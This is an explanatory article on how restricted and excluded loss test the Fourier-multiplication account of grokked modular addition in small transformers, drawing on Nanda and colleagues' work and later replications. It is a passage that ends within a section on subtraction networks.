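# How restricted and excluded loss test the Fourier explanation of modular addition in small transformers

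## Modular addition, delayed generalisation and the Fourier algorithm

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus. A clock face uses a modulus of 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Neural network researchers have used the task heavily since 2022 because a tiny network can learn it, and because the network often fits its training examples almost at once but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. In 2022 and 2023 Neel Nanda and co-authors analysed such a network and argued that it adds by trigonometry, using a handful of frequencies. Part of their evidence comes from two altered loss measurements. Restricted loss is computed after keeping only those frequencies in the network's output, and excluded loss after removing only those frequencies.

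### The task and the network

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets the modulus P to 113 in its main experiment. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and 112, and has to produce (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 60 and 70, the answer is 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested on the rest.

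Each number enters the network as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 in the position for that number and 0s elsewhere. In this encoding, 6 is no nearer to 7 than to 90, so the network must learn any arithmetic structure it uses from the training pairs.

The network itself is a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the architecture behind current language models. It reads three symbols, "a", "b" and "=", and the computation passes through four stages:

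- The embedding is a lookup table that replaces each symbol with a vector of 128 numbers. The network adds a further learned vector for the symbol's position.
- The attention layer carries information from the positions of a and b to the position of "=". It has four "heads", and each head computes a weight for every position and adds up the vectors there in proportion to those weights.
- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) has 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of what has arrived at "=" and outputs that sum if it is positive, zero if not.
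- The unembedding turns the result into 113 logits, raw scores for the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

Transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting the one around the MLP did not change accuracy, so they could treat the logits as the 512 neuron activations multiplied by a single 113 × 512 matrix. Much of the later argument relies on this neuron-to-logit map, W_L.

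Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single update on the full training set, with a weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little towards zero at each update, so a weight stays large only if fitting the training data keeps offsetting the decay.

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss. To compute it, the softmax function first converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The loss on one pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, and the loss on a set of pairs is the average. A uniform guess gives each answer a probability of 1/113, so its loss is ln 113, or about 4.73. The loss can exceed this chance level when a network confidently picks wrong answers, which happens when someone deletes a part it needs. The finished network of the main experiment has a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷,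 which corresponds to a probability of the correct answer about one part in four million below 1.

### Grokking

This delayed generalisation to unseen inputs, long after the network has fitted its training data, is called grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it, in a two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 97 with half of the equations as training data. Accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in under 1,000 updates. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 updates and took close to a million to catch up. By the usual rules of thumb, anyone watching the run would have stopped it long before then, because the network was memorising and its loss on unseen equations was getting worse.

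The addition network follows the same pattern in less time. It fits its 3,830 training pairs early, and its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup.

Grokking is sensitive to the training settings. With P = 113, Nanda and colleagues saw it when they trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. At 60% and above the network generalised straight away, and at 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand small networks on a simpler task, deciding whether the first three digits of a binary string contain an odd number of 1s. They found that grokking also occurs only within a certain range of weight decay. With too little, the network memorises without generalising.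 Somewhat more produces the delay, more again makes training and test loss fall together, and too much prevents any learning.

It is unclear whether grokking requires weight decay. Nanda and colleagues could not get grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other regulariser, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Yet the million-update run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that instabilities in the optimiser act as a hidden regulariser in such runs, which is a reasonable guess.

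### Fourier transforms, on a line and on a grid

The proposed algorithm works with waves, and so do both altered losses. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Take any function f of a number x between 0 and 112, for instance one of the 128 embedding coordinates followed across all 113 inputs. There is exactly one way to write it as a constant plus multiples of

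cos(2πkx/113) and sin(2πkx/113), for k = 1, 2, …, 56.

The frequency k is the number of full cycles a wave completes as x runs once through the 113 numbers. Frequencies above 56 add nothing new, because on whole numbers they repeat the lower ones. For example, the cosine of frequency 99 equals that of frequency 14, and the sine differs only in sign. That leaves a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines, or 113 waves for 113 values. To find a wave's coefficient, which measures how much of that wave f contains, one multiplies f by the wave at each x, adds up the products and rescales. The waves are orthogonal, so each coefficient is independent of the rest, and adding up the waves multiplied by their coefficients recovers f exactly.

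The Fourier transform loses no information, and it makes regularity in a list of numbers easy to see. A list of random numbers has sizeable coefficients on all 113 waves, while a list that rises and falls periodically has a few large ones and almost nothing elsewhere. The transform also allows precise edits, since one can set a chosen coefficient to zero, transform back, and get the same list minus one wave.

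For a fixed answer c, the logit is a function of both a and b, so its values form a table with 113 rows and 113 columns. The two-dimensional Fourier transform writes this table as a weighted sum of products, each a wave in a times a wave in b, with the constant counted as a wave. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such products, as many as there are entries in the table.

For a single frequency k, with w = 2πk/113, four of these products multiply a wave in a by a wave in b at that same frequency. Two combinations of the four matter most:

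cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These are the sum directions for frequency k. If we flip the middle signs, the same four products give waves in a − b instead.

A sum direction has the same value at every pair with the same total modulo 113, so it forms diagonal stripes on the table. Conversely, any table whose entries depend only on (a + b) mod 113 is a mixture of the constant and the 112 sum directions. An ideal adder therefore needs only 113 of the 12,769 dimensions and can leave the other 12,656 at zero. Memorised answers need not be confined to those 113 dimensions. Nanda and colleagues expected memorisation to spread thinly over all the waves, and excluded loss relies on that expectation.

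### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Nanda and colleagues claim that the trained network computes as follows, for each of a few frequencies in parallel.

The algorithm first turns each number into a rotation. At frequency 14, the number a becomes a rotation through 14a/113 of a full circle, so increasing a by 1 adds a little under 45 degrees. The resulting point has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2π · 14/113. The embedding can supply these coordinates because it is a lookup table, which can hold any values.

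Adding two numbers now amounts to performing one rotation after the other, and the modulus needs no separate step because whole turns don't change the end point. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, 150 corresponds to 18.584 turns and 37 to 4.584 turns, and both end at the same point on the circle. The network holds coordinates rather than angles, so to combine the rotations it has to evaluate the two identities above, which multiply terms that depend on a by terms that depend on b.

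Computing these products is the hard step because a matrix can only scale its inputs and add them. The products therefore have to come from the non-linear parts of the network, and Nanda and colleagues locate them in the attention layer and the MLP. Attention is a natural place for them because a head multiplies weights that depend on the two numbers by vectors that also depend on those numbers.

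With cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) in hand, the network scores each candidate answer c by a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step is a weighted sum that W_L can compute by storing those constants in its rows. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The network adds the scores from the different frequencies to get the logit for c.

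A trained network's key frequencies are the ones it uses in this way. Nanda and colleagues found them by applying the one-variable transform to the weights. In the main network, the embedding has non-negligible size at only six of the 56 frequencies, and five of those matter later in the network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These five also account for nearly all of W_L, and removing them leaves a residual with under 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

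Those five frequencies are particular to that network. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights settled on other sets of three or four, one of them on 2, 9, 19 and 31. A network trained on 80% of the pairs used just two, and one trained with dropout used nine. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the dependence on starting weights, worked out for a simpler network without attention. Inside each neuron all the frequencies grow at once, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights outgrows the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats as open the question of why gradient training arrives at waves in the first place, because a network's ability to represent modular addition with Fourier features does not mean that training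 must find them.

### Why one frequency is not enough

In exact arithmetic a single frequency would be enough, because cos(w(a+b−c)) reaches its maximum only at the correct answer. However, some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, an answer 8 away from the correct one scores 0.998 against 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full cycle of 113. Every other frequency has the same problem at a different distance, because 113 is prime and each frequency arranges the 113 numbers around the circle in a different order.

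Power and colleagues may have seen such an arrangement in 2022. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition modulo 97, the numbers lined up in steps of 8. Frequency 12 would produce that order because 12 × 8 = 96, which is one short of 97.

Adding frequencies helps because their near misses fall in different places. With equal weight on all five key frequencies, the scores at a few distances from the right answer are:

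| Distance | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |
| 22 | −0.152 | 0.392 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 0.712 | 2.39 |

Frequency 35 sharply lowers the score of the answer 8 away from the correct one, but not that of the answer 16 away, where its cosine is close to its peak. Frequency 52 accounts for most of the reduction there. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56 for frequency 52 at this answer, but the cosine is −0.65.) The answer 16 away is still the highest-scoring wrong answer, and it trails the correct one by 2.41. With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer led the best wrong one by about 0.0015.

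The margin matters because softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities. To make the correct answer a thousand times as probable as the runner-up, a network using only frequency 14 would have to multiply its logits by about 4,500, while one using all five frequencies would have to multiply them by only 2.9. Weight decay penalises large multipliers, and Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason why trained networks use several frequencies.

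By the same logic, using more frequencies should work even better. With all 56 at equal weight, the correct answer scores 56 and every wrong one exactly −0.5. He and colleagues found networks with 512 neurons, trained on a modulus of only 23, whose neurons covered all 11 available frequencies. The transformer with P = 113 has the same number of neurons for 56 frequencies but uses only five. If the Fourier account of it is right, the correct answer should still have the highest logit after everything except those five frequencies is removed, but not after only those five are removed.

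## How the two losses were defined, 2022 to 2023

Nanda turned that prediction into two measurements in 2022, when he published a first account of the network with a notebook of code. The 2023 paper renamed one of them and redefined both. In every version, the experimenter runs the network unchanged, edits the recorded logits and computes a new loss from the edited logits. The versions differ in how much the edit deletes and in which input pairs the loss covers.

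### Trig loss and single-frequency exclusion

Restricted loss began as "trig loss". For every answer c, Nanda kept only the part of the logit table along the sum directions of the five key frequencies, then computed the loss. Each frequency has two such directions, so he kept ten of 12,769 dimensions. He meant this loss to measure how well the network performs using the generalising algorithm without the memorised answers.

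Excluded loss had its present name from the start, but Nanda at first calculated it for one frequency at a time. He deleted the two sum directions of that frequency, left the other 12,767 dimensions alone and measured the loss on the training pairs. This gave one curve for each of five frequencies. He reasoned that the deletion should greatly increase the loss if the network uses trigonometry to answer its training pairs, and barely change it if the network has memorised them.

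Deleting one of five equally weighted frequencies from an ideal adder shrinks the correct answer's lead but leaves it first. Without frequency 52, for example, the lead over the answer 16 away falls from 2.41 to 0.76. Since the loss grows roughly exponentially as the lead shrinks, it can rise by orders of magnitude while every answer stays correct. Deleting all five frequencies leaves 113 equal logits and a loss of 4.73, the chance level.

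Nanda also computed trig loss separately on the training pairs and the unseen pairs, and the two curves matched. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, reproduced the analysis with code from the ARENA course, much of it written by Nanda, and found that trig loss on the training pairs matched trig loss on the full set. Both took this as a sign that only the general solution uses the sum directions.

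The match between the training average and the overall average is weaker evidence than it looks, because the definition nearly guarantees it. The ten sum directions depend on a and b only through their sum modulo 113, so all pairs with the same sum have the same edited logits and the same loss. About 34 of the 113 pairs for each sum are in the training set, so both averages are taken over the same 113 losses, one per sum, with almost the same weights. They would therefore be close even for a network that had memorised everything.

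### The 2023 procedures

Nanda and colleagues define restricted loss by a procedure that comes to five steps:

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs and record the 113 logits for each, about 1.44 million numbers in total.
2. For each answer c, arrange its logits in a table over a and b, and apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform.
3. Set every coefficient to zero except the constant and the 20 terms that correspond to cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) for the five key frequencies.
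4. Transform back, which gives an edited logit for every a, b and c.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss from the edited logits.

For excluded loss, step 3 instead sets only the key frequencies to zero. It now removes all five at once, which gives one curve instead of the five in 2022, although an appendix still shows the version that removes them one at a time. Step 5 uses only the training pairs.

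Excluded loss has to be computed only on the training pairs, because a network that has only memorised gets most unseen pairs wrong even before the deletion. If it covered all pairs, 70% of them would be unseen, and the loss would be high from the start. On the training pairs, the unedited loss is close to zero after memorisation, so a high excluded loss must come from the deletion. Balcells describes excluded loss as covering the entire dataset, but the accompanying code computes it on the training pairs, as in the 2023 definition.

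The earlier steps need more than the training pairs, however, because the waves are orthogonal only over the complete table, not over a random 30% of its cells. The transform therefore also needs the network's logits on unseen pairs, and the amount it subtracts from a training pair's logits depends partly on them. Nanda noticed this in 2022 and thought that fitting the waves to the training logits alone, by linear regression, would probably work as well.

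### Ten, twenty or forty components

The phrase "the key frequencies" is ambiguous in a way that affects the result. Apart from the constant, a single frequency k has eight terms in the two-dimensional transform. Four are linear, depending on only one input: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The other four are products, which combine into two waves in a + b and two waves in a − b. Five key frequencies therefore amount to 10 dimensions counting only the waves in a + b, 20 counting all the products, and 40 counting the linear terms as well.

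Trig loss used 10 components, and the 2023 definition of restricted loss uses 20 plus the constant. In a separate check on the finished network, Nanda and colleagues kept only 40 components. They do not list the 40, but five frequencies with eight terms each would give that number without the constant.

Even the count of 20 allows two readings. Written out as products, the ten sum directions involve exactly 20 terms, because each direction combines two products. One can keep those 20 terms in the fixed combinations that make up the sum directions, or let each keep its own coefficient, in which case waves in a − b survive too. On the finished network the difference is small. For frequency 52, Nanda and colleagues report that one of the signals passing from the neurons to the logits is

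60.5 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 65.5 sin(wa)sin(wb),

which is the same function as

63.0 cos(w(a+b)) − 2.5 cos(w(a−b)).

The unwanted wave is 4% the size of the wanted one, the largest mismatch among the ten signals listed. Earlier in training, before the network relies on sums, the two readings could differ more.

A definition of restricted loss must also specify whether to keep the constant term, which is each answer's average logit over all 12,769 pairs. If all 113 averages were equal, deleting them would change nothing, because softmax ignores a number added to every logit. Where they differ, deleting them raises some answers relative to others on every pair, which changes the loss for reasons unrelated to frequencies or memorisation. Balcells keeps the ten sum directions and applies a "bias correction", which adds each answer's average logit back in. Excluded loss does not have this problem because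 it leaves the constant term in place.

The published losses differ widely between versions. The first two rows below come from Nanda and colleagues, the third from Balcells:

| What remains of the logits | Loss before | Loss after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Fourier components | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3-fold |
| Five cosines, cos(w(a+b−c)), with one fitted weight each | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5-fold |
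| 10 sum directions and the constant | 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁹ | 191-fold |

All three rows appear to describe the same trained network. Balcells finds the same five frequencies as Nanda and colleagues and the same 433 neurons tuned to them, including 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14. The starting losses differ, probably because Balcells averages over all 12,769 pairs, while the 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ figure is a test loss. A training loss of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ would explain the difference, and Nanda noted in 2022 that the finished network still does somewhat better on its training pairs.

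The loss falls in every row, and it falls furthest in the third, which keeps a quarter as many wave components as the first. This is partly because linear terms and waves in a − b vary between pairs with the same total, and therefore the same answer. They widen the correct answer's lead on some pairs and narrow it on others. The loss depends exponentially on the lead, so the narrowed pairs account for most of the average. If a ripple adds 2 to the lead on half the pairs and subtracts 2 on the other half, the average lead is unchanged but the average loss is 3.8 times as high. The missing constant may also raise the loss of the 40-component version, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

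The five-cosine fit simplifies the most of the three, replacing 1.44 million logits with five numbers. It uses one weight per frequency for all 113 answers, whereas the ten-direction version has separate coefficients for each answer.

Measurements of losses this small also depend on numerical precision. In 32-bit precision, the smallest nonzero loss the standard routine can return for a single pair is 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, so at a true loss of 10⁻⁹ nearly every pair would come out as exactly zero. Nanda's code converts the logits to higher precision before computing the loss, and so does Balcells's.

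### Why memorised answers should survive exclusion

Memorised answers are expected to have little weight in the deleted directions. That weight can be calculated using idealised logit tables instead of a trained network.

For one memorised pair, the logit table for its answer has a 1 in a single cell and 0 in the other 12,768. The energy of a table is the sum of its squared entries, which here is 1. The share of that energy along a wave is the wave's squared value in the cell containing the 1, divided by the sum of the wave's squares over the whole table. That sum is 12,769/2 for both cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). Because cos² + sin² = 1, the two directions together hold 2/12,769 of the energy, whichever cell contains the 1. The ten sum directions hold 10/12,769, or 0.08%.

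A network memorises thousands of pairs, though, and correct answers have a pattern. Consider an ideal lookup table of 30% of the pairs. For a given answer c, it has a 1 in each training cell whose total is c, about 0.3 × 113 = 34 cells, and 0 everywhere else. A sum direction has the same value in all of these cells, so their contributions add up and never cancel. With n cells, the squared overlap with the wave grows as n² while the energy grows as n, which makes the share n times larger than for a single cell:

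0.3 × 113 × 10/12,769 = 0.3 × 10/113 ≈ 2.7%.

Deleting all 40 components would raise this only to about 2.8%, because the other 30 have no such alignment with the total.

If each memorised answer has a logit of 20 and all other logits are 0, the training loss is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, close to that of the real finished network. Excluding the ten sum directions raises it to about 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, which is still negligible. Keeping only those ten directions and the constant gives a loss of about 4.2, a little better than chance. By contrast, restriction leaves the loss of the ideal five-frequency adder unchanged, and exclusion raises it to 4.73.

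Learning to add does not by itself raise excluded loss. The network also has to depend heavily on the frequencies that the experimenter deletes. For example, a lookup table of all 12,769 pairs would add perfectly, but only 10/113, or 8.8%, of its energy would be in the ten directions, so excluding them would leave its loss below 10⁻⁵.

A real memorising network may differ from the ideal table, because the training data does not determine its logits on the unseen 70% of cells, which the transform also includes. Nanda wrote in 2022 that he did not understand how the network implements memorisation, so the idea that the early network's logits are spread across frequencies is a plausible assumption.

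### Choosing the key frequencies

Both losses require choosing a set of frequencies first. For networks other than the main one, Nanda and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the neuron-to-logit map W_L along the 113 answers and select the frequencies with "nontrivial" coefficients. They state no numerical threshold, but the resulting matrices are sparse enough that the choice is usually easy. W_L is also more reliable than the embedding for this purpose, because the main network's embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, that the network does not use.

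Balcells finds the main network's five frequencies with a different method. For each neuron, Balcells adds up the energy in the constant and the eight terms of each frequency, then records the frequency with the highest total. Across all 512 neurons, that frequency is always 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. Because the methods agree, the choice of frequencies is unlikely to be an artefact of one method.

Both methods find the frequencies by examining the finished network, and the experimenter then applies the same frequencies to every earlier snapshot. Neither loss can therefore be computed during training, because nobody yet knows which frequencies the network will end up with.

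In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues propose a version of excluded loss that does not require choosing which frequencies to exclude. It is the largest loss obtained by excluding each of the 56 frequencies in turn. They do not show its curves, but report that they look broadly similar to those of the main version.

This variant still assumes that the network relies on only a few frequencies. If a network used all 56 with equal weight, deleting any one of them would cut the correct answer's lead from 56.5 to no less than 54.5. The largest of the 56 excluded losses would hardly change, even though the network did all its adding with the Fourier algorithm.

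## Keeping or removing the key frequencies in a finished network

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the Fourier account's prediction on the finished main network. Keeping only the logit components at the five key frequencies lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. They also deleted each of the 56 frequencies in turn from otherwise intact logits. The loss rose significantly when they deleted a key frequency (14, 35, 41, 42 or 52) and did not rise when they deleted any of the other 51.

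They then ran both edits on the four networks that started from other random weights, using each network's own key frequencies.

| Key frequencies | Unedited test loss | Loss without the key frequencies | Loss with only the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
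| 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by a factor of 3.4 to 3.9, about as much as in the main network. Removing them pushed the loss of all four networks above the chance level of 4.73. In the main network, a closely related edit that removed from the neuron activations the ten directions through which W_L reads the key frequencies gave a loss of 5.27.

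### Why deleting parts of the logits lowers the loss

Part of the improvement comes from removing differences in logits between pairs with the same total. These differences raise the average loss, so removing them would help in any network. If we delete every wave except the constant and the sum directions, each pair's logits become the average logits of the 113 pairs that share its total. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. This deletion therefore cannot raise the loss over all 12,769 pairs, whatever the network has learned.

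That guarantee covers 12,656 of the dimensions that restriction deletes, but not the other 102, which are the sum directions of the 51 frequencies outside the key set. The result is informative because deleting those 102 could have ruined the network but didn't.

The lookup table of all 12,769 pairs would fail this test because its signal is spread evenly over the 56 frequencies. If it gave correct answers a logit of 20 and all others 0, keeping only the constant and any five frequencies would leave a loss of about 3.1.

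Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, measured the harmless and harmful parts separately. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, with three random seeds per task, and split the logits into a part from the key frequencies, a part from the other frequencies, and a residual, which is what remains after subtracting both from the raw logits.

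For addition, the key frequencies alone gave a loss of 4.985 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the other frequencies raised the loss only to 4.989 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the residual instead doubled it to 1.015 × 10⁻⁷, about the same as the unedited network's loss. The residual therefore accounts for essentially all of the unedited network's extra loss.

It is less clear why training leaves a harmful residual in place. One likely reason is that the MLP neurons produce linear terms and waves in a − b along with the waves in a + b, and cancelling them takes extra weight, which weight decay penalises. Editing the logits after training avoids this penalty. Nanda and colleagues also argue that training with weight decay settles where the gain from larger logits balances the penalty on larger weights, so a finished network never has the lowest loss it could reach.

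### How small the improvement is

The network answers every pair correctly before the edit, so only its confidence can improve. The edit cuts the combined probability of all the wrong answers from about one in 4 million to about one in 14 million.

The change in the logits is modest. The loss depends exponentially on the correct answer's lead, so a 3.3-fold reduction in loss means the lead grows by only ln 3.3, or 1.2, from about 15.2 to 16.4. Multiplying all the logits by 1.08 would have lowered the loss by the same amount without any Fourier analysis. Nanda and colleagues note in a footnote that scaling up the logits is the easiest way to lower the loss once accuracy is perfect.

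For these reasons, the 70% drop in loss adds little to the case for the algorithm. The result supports the algorithm because the loss stayed far below 3 and 4.73, and a threefold rise, to 7 × 10⁻⁷, would have supported it almost as well.

### Why exclusion can do worse than chance

A network's loss is worse than chance when it is confident in answers that are no more likely than others to be right. A network that put 90% of the probability on a random answer and spread the rest evenly would have an average loss of about 7.0, close to what three of the four networks scored without their key frequencies.

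If we delete every sum direction, not only those at the key frequencies, the loss over the full table cannot fall below ln 113. All the other waves average to zero over the 113 pairs with a given total, so the average leftover logits are the same for every total. The loss equals ln 113 only if the leftover logits are the same for all 113 answers on every pair.

Exclusion, as Nanda and colleagues define it, keeps the sum directions at the other frequencies, so the network could in principle still use them. The addition networks studied by Furuta and colleagues could not, since those frequencies alone gave a loss of 4.576, about the same as chance (ln 97, or 4.575, for a modulus of 97). The residual alone gave a loss of 5.385, which is worse than chance. In the unedited network, the residual is a small variation on top of a large correct signal, but after exclusion it alone determines the answer.

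The leftover logits do not have to be large to push the loss above chance. If they were random numbers with a standard deviation of σ, the loss would exceed chance by about σ²/2. A standard deviation of 2 would bring the loss to about 6.7, while the correct answer leads by around 15 in the intact network. The network that scored 11 has only three key frequencies, and the signal its neurons send at frequency 44 is the strongest listed for any of the five networks. With fewer frequencies, each wave has to be larger to produce the same lead, and the by-products probably grow with it.

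An excluded loss above chance therefore measures how uneven the remaining logits are after the key frequencies are removed. Both networks lose the ability to add without those frequencies, so the one with an excluded loss of 11 does not depend on them more than the one with 6.5.

### Sufficient together and necessary together

Nanda and colleagues write that the sweep confirms that the five frequencies are "necessary components of the transformer". But the edits change the logits after the network has finished computing, so they show only which components of the output are sufficient or necessary for a low loss. Any other computation that produced the same logits would pass both tests.

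The words also apply to the five frequencies as a set, not to each one. We can use the algorithm to predict how much depends on a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues list the strength of the signal that the neurons pass to the logits at each frequency. On average, it is about 44 for frequency 14, 42 for 35, 45 for 41, 67 for 42 and 64 for 52. If these figures refer to waves scaled to unit length, multiplying by √(2/113) converts them to logit amplitudes of 5.9, 5.6, 5.9, 8.9 and 8.5. An ideal adder with those amplitudes has a loss of about 9 × 10⁻⁸, close to the measured 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, which suggests that the conversion is right.

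Keeping only one of the five frequencies in this ideal adder gives a loss between 2.7 and 3.0, about the same as guessing evenly among 15 to 20 answers. Each frequency alone does better than chance, but none is sufficient.

Removing one key frequency has a much milder effect than removing all five. In a replication on the same network, Balcells filtered each neuron in the five frequency groups down to its group's frequency, then left out one group's contribution at a time. Unlike the sweep, this edit acts on neurons rather than logits. The 79 neurons that belong to no group stayed in, so a little of the removed frequency may have stayed too. The table compares the resulting losses with those the ideal adder predicts when we delete the same frequency from its logits.

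| Frequency removed | Neurons in its group | Nearest rival, by distance from the correct answer | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 22 | 0.00008 | 0.0002 |
| 35 | 93 | 24 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| 41 | 145 | 48 | 0.0011 | 0.0019 |
| 42 | 87 | 39 | 0.0028 | 0.0052 |
| 52 | 64 | 16 | 0.019 | 0.024 |

The prediction ranks the five frequencies correctly and is within a factor of about 2.5 for each. The measured losses are all somewhat higher, as expected if ripples narrow the lead on some pairs. A group's size is a poor predictor of its importance. Frequency 41 has the most neurons, but removing it raises the loss far less than removing frequency 52, which has fewer than half as many. Frequency 52 matters most here, as it did with equal weights, because without it the lead over the answer 16 away drops from 18.7 to 4.7.

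These losses are far below the chance level of 4.73. Even a loss of 0.024 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct answer. Keeping the loss near 10⁻⁷ therefore requires every key frequency, but the network can still answer correctly with any one of them removed.

With only frequency 14 left, the correct answer's lead in the ideal adder would be about 0.009. In a real network, ripples with a standard deviation anywhere near 2 would be much larger than that lead. The network stops working somewhere between one deletion and five, but the sweep can't show where because it removes only one frequency at a time.

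### Choosing and testing frequencies on the same network

One objection is that the experimenters found the key frequencies by inspecting the network and tested them on the same network. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 frequencies, so a search might find a set that passes by chance.

The lookup table above is a partial answer to this. When the correct signal is spread evenly across frequencies, as it is there, no set of five would give a low restricted loss, even by luck. Nanda and colleagues also chose the frequencies by the size of the weights in W_L rather than by searching for sets with a low loss.

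The sweep is a more direct control because it treats all 56 frequencies alike. Deleting a frequency that the network relied on heavily would have raised the loss, and deleting any single frequency outside the chosen five did not. The sweep could still miss weak frequencies that matter only together, but keeping the five and deleting the other 51 at once rules that out.

Neither test compares the chosen frequencies with a random set of the same size. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, using fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and no attention. They trained the networks on addition modulo 31, which has only 15 frequencies. They ranked the frequencies by their total power in the first layer's weights, which requires no data, then kept or removed the top few and measured accuracy on pairs that the network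 had not seen. As a control, they repeated this with 20 random draws of frequencies for each network. The results below are averages over five networks, and chance accuracy is 3%.

| Number of frequencies kept or removed | Keep strongest | Keep random | Remove strongest | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 44% | 83% |
| 6 | 86% | 40% | 19% | 62% |
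| 8 | 97% | 58% | 6% | 44% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 2% | 27% |

Keeping only the strongest frequencies preserved performance better than keeping the same number of random ones, and removing the strongest hurt it more. This held in all five networks for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14. The gap is wide even though the random sets overlap with the strongest ones. A random draw of six from the 15 frequencies contains 2.4 of the top six on average.

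Sager and colleagues repeated the comparison with a modified training rule that gives each first-layer neuron a gradient of the same size. The rule spreads the computation over nearly all the neurons in that layer, whereas ordinary training leaves about a third nearly unused. The strongest frequencies still mattered most, but by a smaller margin. Keeping the top six gave 69% accuracy, compared with 43% for six random ones.

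This control supports the general method more than it supports the 2023 numbers. Sager and colleagues filtered frequencies at the input, whereas restricted and excluded loss filter them at the output. Their networks are also much less sparse. An ordinary network needed about 6.7 of its 15 frequencies to recover 95% of its full accuracy, compared with five of 56 in the transformer. Accuracy also falls gradually as frequencies are removed, so which ones count as key depends partly on the cutoff the experimenter chooses.

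For the main transformer, comparing the key frequencies with random sets at the logits would probably be very one-sided. A random draw of five frequencies from 56 contains none of the key ones 61% of the time, and the sum directions that remain would then be close to useless.

### Subtraction

Subtraction modulo a prime is addition with b replaced by −b, so the Fourier algorithm needs only a change of sign. One might expect the two tests to come out the same way. In the subtraction networks of Furuta and colleagues they did not:

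| Part of the logits kept | Loss, addition | Loss, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.008 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.336 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies | 4.985 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.714 |
| Key and other frequencies | 4.989 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.558 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 1.015 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.348 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Other frequencies | 4.576 | 7.741 |
| Residual | 5.385 | 21.79 |
| Other frequencies and residual | 5.383 | 21.88 |

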